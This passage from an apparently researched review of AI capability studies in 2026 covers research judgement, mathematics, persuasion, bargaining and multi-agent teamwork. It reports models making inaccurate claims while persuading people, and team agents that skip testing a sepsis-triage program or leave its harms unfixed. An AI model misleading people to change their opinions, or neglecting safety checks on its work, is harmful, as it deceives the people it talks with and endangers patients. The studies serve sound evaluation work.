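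Opus 4.8 therefore did better than experienced researchers at improving a score but much worse at answering an open question. A plausible reason is that a score is easier to check, but the researchers also had different amounts of time. Those in the safety study had only a working day, while the NeurIPS authors had spent months on their questions.

Some long, messy tasks are not open-ended in this sense. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026), from the same research project, tested whether an agent could build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The agent succeeded, needing help only once, when it lost track of where it had saved some login details. It is easy to check whether an app is in the store, but an agent has no equally clear sign that it has answered a research question.

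The NeurIPS experiment shows a large gap in the summer of 2026, but one experiment can't show that the gap is growing. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat it regularly so they can compare results across several generations of models.

### Research judgement

Two tests of research judgement appear to give opposite results. In one of them, a benchmark that Todd describes, a model designs experiments to find the best way to achieve a result, such as adapting another model to a task. A model with better judgement chooses more informative experiments and needs less computing power to reach the same performance. Scores began to rise faster around the start of 2026.

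In the other test, *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a model reads two proposals for AI safety research and picks the better one. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and experienced researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs for which the researchers were confident about which proposal was better, and estimate that another researcher would agree with them 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November, newer models scored near or below chance, with GPT-6.2 Astra below it.

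With only 92 pairs, luck has a large effect. A score of 60% means about 55 correct answers, and a model that guessed would do at least that well about 4% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for Fable 5 runs from about 50% to 70%, so it may not have been much better than chance, and a fall from 60% to about 50% doesn't show that newer models have poorer judgement. TASTE is good evidence that models are weak at this task, and probably worse than researchers, but it is poor evidence about their rate of progress.

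The tests also measure different things. The experiment design benchmark gives the model a goal and rewards it for reaching that goal with few resources. TASTE tests whether a model can judge which goals are worth pursuing before anyone has done the research. As in ronbodkin's division of research taste, judging how to reach a goal is much easier to train, because a developer can check it by running the experiment.

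Researchers' preferences are also an imperfect measure of which proposals are better. Experts have at first disliked many good scientific ideas. If models had unusual but sound judgement, they would score lower on TASTE because of it. There is no evidence that this has happened, but to rule it out, someone would have to carry out both proposals in each pair and compare the results.

The low scores on TASTE matter most for the hope that automated research will lead to general intelligence. Agents can improve any score a company chooses, but if they can't tell which scores are worth improving, people still have to decide, and there are few experienced researchers. OpenAI's description of its own research fits this division of labour.

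### Unevenness within mathematics

Mathematics is a useful comparison because other mathematicians, or a computer, can check any complete proof. If checkability were all that mattered, models should be about equally good at every kind of problem of similar difficulty. In August 2026, a few days after OpenAI announced solutions to ten major problems, the mathematician Timothy Gowers considered whether this was true in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* He called the results extraordinarily impressive, but argued that models could not yet be better than everyone at everything in mathematics. If they were, they would have produced many more results, because they work so much faster than people.

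One popular theory was that models are especially good at finding counterexamples, which are cases where a general claim fails. Counterexamples had settled almost all the most famous problems that models had solved by then. But Gowers pointed out that it is surprisingly hard to say what counts as a counterexample. For example, Ivan Vinogradov proved that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes. This disproves the claim that for every number, there is a larger odd number that is not the sum of three primes. Formally, he found a counterexample to that claim, a number above which every odd number is such a sum, but everyone would call his result a theorem. The theory would also need to explain why models would be better at finding counterexamples than at proving theorems.

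Gowers expected his post to go out of date quickly, and much of it did. Most of OpenAI's October results were not counterexamples, and neither was the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so the counterexample theory now looks wrong, or at least exaggerated. But most of the problems OpenAI had given its model remained unsolved.

Some of the remaining problems may be harder for everyone, and nobody has found a simple rule that separates them from the solved ones. Still, a reliable way to check answers isn't enough to make models equally good at every task whose answers can be checked. If developers found a way to score every kind of open-ended work, they should expect models to be similarly uneven at it.

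### Whether this progress is transfer

Todd argues that AI generalises from tasks that are easier to check to tasks that are harder to check. If so, progress in law or philosophy would come partly from training on mathematics and code. But companies could also have trained their models directly on legal work, in which case the improvement would not be evidence of transfer. Larger models and more pretraining text could produce the same improvement without either kind of training.

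Companies seldom disclose enough to tell these explanations apart, and direct training is quite likely in several of these fields. Developers could train models on contracts as they already do on expense reports, by having another model grade the results against a list of criteria. They can also train models on preferences like those of Text Arena's readers, as Yin and colleagues did with human preferences in their chat experiment.

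In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, frmsaul (2026) describes AI companies automating more and more "number-go-up" tasks, which have an easily checked numerical score, and data firms selling tasks for automated AI research. Designing cheaper experiments is a number-go-up task, so models may have become better at it through practice on similar tasks. They may have received less training in choosing between safety proposals, which is harder to score.

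Progress on LMCA is perhaps the most likely to come from transfer, since companies have less commercial reason to train models on decision theory than on law. Even so, its timing isn't clear evidence that training on mathematics and code caused it. If the heavy practice in those subjects that came with reasoning models were the main cause, progress should have sped up after September 2024, but Todd describes steady improvement since 2023. Better pretraining would explain a steady trend at least as well.

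If enough separate skills add up to general intelligence, it hardly matters which explanation is right, because a company that can train models directly on legal work doesn't need legal skill to transfer from other training. It matters much more for abilities that nobody knows how to train. In *Cognitive Dark Matter*, Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026) argue that AI is uneven because its training data contains too little information about some brain functions, which are hard to infer from behaviour alone. Their examples include knowing the limits of one's own knowledge, learning throughout life, and social reasoning. Improvement in these abilities would be unusually good evidence of transfer, because developers have so little data for training them directly. But Mineault and colleagues also found that current benchmarks mostly fail to measure them.

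## How well AI systems persuade, negotiate and cooperate

Language models can already change strangers' political opinions more than champion debaters can, at least in typed conversation. Mineault and colleagues nonetheless list social reasoning among the abilities that training data covers poorly. Models are less impressive at bargaining, and a group of them often does worse than one model working alone. These abilities differ enough that it makes little sense to ask whether AI has social skill in general.

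### Understanding people

Models do well on written tests of emotional intelligence. *Gender Bias in Emotion Recognition by Large Language Models* (2025) cites a study by Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro in which models such as GPT-4, Claude and Gemini outperformed people on five of these tests and could also write new test questions. However, *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented* (2026) compares nine models, including GPT-5, and finds that those best at recognising emotions often failed to stay empathetic during a conversation.

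In the classic test with Sally and the marble, a child watches a scene and predicts where Sally will look for the marble. Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, instead asked models to give characters particular beliefs by moving objects and sending people in and out of rooms. To give Sally a false belief about where the marble is, for example, a model has to get her out of the room before moving it. GPT-5 succeeded at about 80% of the tasks and was the only one of six models to outperform the 40 human participants. However, its success depended more on the setting, such as a hospital or a wedding, than theirs did, even though the underlying problems were the same.

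It is unclear whether practice in mathematics and code improves reasoning about what others think. Gong, Li and colleagues compared reasoning models with similar ordinary ones in *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026). The reasoning models did better in every comparison on one test of understanding other minds and worse in every comparison on another. On the hardest test, which includes questions about what one character thinks a second thinks a third thinks, DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 scored 54.9%, while its ordinary model V3 scored 69.4%.

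The test setup may have caused some of these failures. Where they could, the researchers limited answers to 2,048 tokens, or roughly 8,000 to 10,000 characters of English. R1's mistakes on the hardest test were concentrated at that length, so it may often have run out of space before reaching an answer. Two of the comparisons also used a single model with its thinking switched on and off, so they measure the effect of thinking at length rather than the effect of technical training.

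De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, found that reasoning models were more robust to changes in a test's wording or details. They think these models find the right answer more reliably but have not learned a new way of reasoning about minds. Reinforcement learning on mathematics often has the same effect in other subjects. If their explanation is right, technical practice can make a model better at using what it learned about people in pretraining, which is some evidence that technical and social ability are not completely separate.

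### What makes a model persuasive

Persuasion is easier to measure, because researchers can ask people their opinions before and after a conversation. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, with 76,977 people in the UK, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political view from 0 to 100, chatted with a model for about nine minutes, and then rated their agreement again. The table shows how many points different changes added to the average shift in opinion.

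| Change | Points added |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in pretraining, with identical later training | 1.8 |
| Using a second model, trained to predict persuasion, to choose each reply (openly available models) | 2.3 |
| The same method with leading companies' models | 0.6 |
| Training on 9,000 successful conversations | 0.3 (possibly chance) |
| Tailoring the conversation to the person | 0.4 |
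| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |

Each of these changes is small, but among the models with identical later training, the largest used about 5,000 times as much computing power as the smallest, which on this trend would add nearly 7 points. Pretraining covers every subject, so a good deal of persuasiveness seems to come with general capability.

Among the companies' own finished models, however, size did not reliably predict persuasiveness. OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o shifted opinions 3.5 points more than its August 2024 version, although the researchers believed the two were the same size. The later training must have made the difference. Outsiders don't know what that training contained, so they can't tell whether OpenAI improved the model's conversation directly or practice in something else carried over.

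A small model, with 8 billion parameters, became more persuasive when a second model chose, at every turn, the reply it judged most persuasive from at least 12 possibilities. The small model's effect rose from about 6 points to 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. But the second model was a version of GPT-4o, so the small model had constant help from a much more capable one. The result therefore does not show that a system can be very persuasive without much general ability.

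The models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information. Models told to use facts and evidence were 27% more persuasive than models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Some techniques that rely more on understanding the listener, such as appealing to their moral values, worked less well than just telling the model to be persuasive. But the information was often wrong. When the newer GPT-4o was told to focus on facts, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

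Persuasion is weaker evidence of social skill than it first appears, because a model can change someone's mind on housing policy by knowing a lot about housing, without understanding that person particularly well.

### Models against skilled persuaders

The experiments in which AI raised more money than professional canvassers also tested how well it changed political opinions. Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI models with ordinary people, the best performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, canvassers, and 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues and spent about eight hours preparing. The models shifted opinions by about 14 points on average, compared with 8.3 for the debaters, 7.2 for the tournament's best performers, 6.9 for the canvassers and 4.7 for ordinary people.

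Many of the debaters then spent two four-hour sessions practising against the AI and studying what it would have written in their place. Their average rose to 9.7 points, but the improvement was small enough that it could have been due to chance. None of the 275 ordinary people, tournament performers and debaters in the comparisons beat the AI's average.

Much of the AI's advantage came from speed. It wrote 294 words per message in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the AI had to write messages of human length at human speed, it was just as persuasive as the coached debaters, who were among the best in the world.

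These results count against the idea that extra ability soon stops helping in social tasks. Elite debaters were far below the limit of what a short conversation can achieve. Narayanan and Kapoor's narrower prediction, about persuading people to act against their own interests, is still untested, because changing an opinion about policy requires no sacrifice and the donations came from a £1 bonus.

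The argument from slow results also doesn't apply to conversations like these. The 2025 experiments produced 56,283 scored conversations, enough to train the model that chose the replies. Persuasion in a single conversation is therefore a checkable task, although the score doesn't measure whether the model told the truth.

### Bargaining

In December 2025, 69 Anthropic employees let Claude buy and sell their belongings. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) reports that the agents agreed 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in the market whose deals were carried out. In two parallel markets, each employee had an even chance of being represented by Claude Opus 4.5 or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The median price was $12. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference.

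Opus is the more capable model in general, so we would expect this result if bargaining skill came with general capability. But the experiment compared only two models, and Anthropic may have trained them differently. The employees didn't notice the difference in skill and rated the two models' deals as equally fair. People may therefore be poor judges of how well an AI negotiates for them.

Models have more trouble when they bargain with people. Research cited in *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026) finds that models are generally capable negotiators, but people can exploit them by being persistent, and they give way on trades when a person would hold out. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (Oh, Aghazada and colleagues, 2026) attributes models' difficulties to limited strategic depth and trouble adapting to people. In that study, better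 instructions and further training substantially improved models' bargaining, so at least part of the weakness comes from a lack of suitable practice.

Refusing to compromise can be a reasonable strategy, however. In the war game in *Age of LLM* (2026), models accepted only one of 14 peace offers and three of 46 ceasefires. Peace gave each side one point, while victory gave the winner three. If losing is worth nothing, a player should refuse peace whenever it has more than a one-in-three chance of winning, so in an even match both sides should refuse.

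Success in such games can also depend heavily on the rules. In the simulated nuclear crises in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 won all its games without a deadline but only a third of those with one. GPT-5.2 won none without a deadline and three quarters with one. Each model played only 12 games, but such a large reversal is a good reason not to rank models' strategic skill by a single contest.

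#### Diplomacy

The board game Diplomacy comes closer to politics. Seven players compete for control of Europe and negotiate privately before everyone moves at once. No promise is binding, and hardly anyone can win without allies. In 2022 Meta's system Cicero finished in the top 10% of players who had played more than one game in an online league. Meta built it only for Diplomacy, combining a language model that wrote messages with a separate planning program that helped choose moves. Cicero showed that a specialised system could negotiate well enough to win, but not that a broadly trained model would learn to do so.

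It's also hard to tell how much Cicero's conversation contributed to its success. Meta's related system Diplodocus played a version of the game without messages, in which players must guess each other's intentions from their moves. In *AI Finds A Way* (2026), an expert player describes an opening in which Diplodocus, playing Germany, relied completely on one alliance. People learn to avoid such risks with experience, but the opening worked well for Diplodocus. Good planning can therefore help produce good alliances even without conversation.

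We have learned little from later work about the social part of the game. The language model in *DipLLM* (2025) played against Cicero, but without negotiation. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) points out that many studies of language models in Diplomacy focus on the final result and largely overlook what players say to each other.

### Working in groups

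Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, asked Claude models to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, which was impossible. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis. Treating just 27 of them, the fewest that would meet the 95% target, at $4,000 each and discharging the other 73 patients at $500 each would cost an average of $1,445 per patient, so the models had to decide how much safety to give up.

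In one task, teams of models wrote programs that caught fewer cases than programs written by single models. Each team had a manager and eight programmers, all copies of the same model. The gap was 59 percentage points for Mythos Preview, the most capable model, about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and five points or less for two weaker models. But in another task, building a news recommender that should avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points, while the others had gaps of 12 to 17. Greater general capability did not reliably make the models better at working together.

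Agents in teams tended to do only their own part. They were less likely than a single agent to test the finished program, or to fix it if they saw that it missed sick patients. In the sepsis task, 84% of the single agent's advantage disappeared once the researchers adjusted for whether anyone had tested the program, noticed harm and tried to fix it. These behaviours explained less of the gap in the news task. Group chats and reviews of each other's work didn't reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to put one agent in charge of safety, with authority to change anyone's work, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements for everyone.

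*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested agents that each acted for a different person, where those people had to share something, such as a budget or a clinic's calendar. In one set of scenarios, 4 to 16 researchers shared a budget for overnight computing jobs. When one copy of Claude Opus 5 acted for everyone, it achieved 64% of the best possible result. Separate copies achieved 30% when they could message each other and 7% when they couldn't. Many agents in large teams did nothing. With GPT-5.6-sol, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 82% in teams of four to 25% in teams of sixteen.

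Some failures had simple causes. When agents arranged a group meal or trip, one person made a special request, such as eating early because of medication. The other agents nearly always sent this request to the agent placing the order, but that agent often completed the order before the message reached it. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed attempts with a rule that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages. With Opus 5, 73% of these reruns succeeded, compared with 46% of reruns without the rule. At the clinic, clearer instructions about booking urgent patients raised the Opus 5 team's success from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the 84.3% that a single copy had achieved.

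Copies of the same model can also coordinate poorly because they reason alike. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents choose between two services, one that can complete six jobs and one that can complete two. If they all reason identically and choose the larger service, only six jobs get done instead of eight. Giving each agent a different random number helped because it gave them a reason to choose differently. People in a group rarely need such help, since they already think differently.

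None of these experiments compared the agents with human teams, so they don't show that AI cooperates worse than people do. People also leave problems for someone else, and a single agent has the advantage of having all the information. But the results are the best evidence so far that a social ability can lag behind general capability. Because rules and instructions improved the results so much, the models may lack the habit of taking responsibility for the group more than the ability. Developers could probably train this habit, since a computer can score the outcome of a shared budget or a clinic's bookings.

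### Influence over months

No experiment has yet tested an AI system on anything close to political skill in the full sense. A hospital finance director who wants to close a ward, for example, needs the support of doctors, the board and perhaps the local council, who want different things and talk to each other. She may have to help a colleague in March to get his vote in October. If she misleads someone, they will remember it the next time she needs them.

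The longest follow-up of AI persuasion measured how much of a conversation's effect lasted, not what an AI could achieve through continued contact. When Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after the fundraising conversations, neither the AI nor the canvassers detectably affected a new decision to donate. The human persuaders were also strangers to the participants, so the AI might have less of an advantage over a friend or a trusted colleague.

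Studies of longer relationships with AI usually last only weeks. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) describes a four-week trial of whether people become dependent on models that try to form a relationship with them, and a three-week study of the effects of flattery. Both studies measured how AI affects its users, but not whether it can use their trust to get something done. In the bargaining game in *Choose Your Agent* (2026), people did better when an AI negotiated for them than when it only gave them advice. But each player had at most nine turns, which is too few to show how trust develops.

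*Trust Between AI Agents* (2026) measures trust by how often an agent spends resources to check a teammate's work. The more capable models checked a reliable teammate 60–85% less often, while smaller models hardly changed how often they checked. After a failure, trust returned slowly. This suggests that the ability to learn whom to trust may improve with general capability, but earning the trust of people with reason to be suspicious is much harder.

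Most research has also involved one person and one AI, as *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) points out, whereas a coalition needs at least three parties. The board game Diplomacy has seven players, but its rules are fixed and the players' relationships need not outlast the game. So the argument that political skill depends on unwritten knowledge of particular people remains largely untested.

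The argument from slow results is also much stronger for political skill than for persuasion. The 56,283 conversations that trained the reply-choosing model, at nine minutes each, add up to just under a year. The same number of six-month campaigns to win over a board would total about 28,000 years. A company could run many campaigns at once, but it would need thousands of organisations willing to let an AI practise on them.
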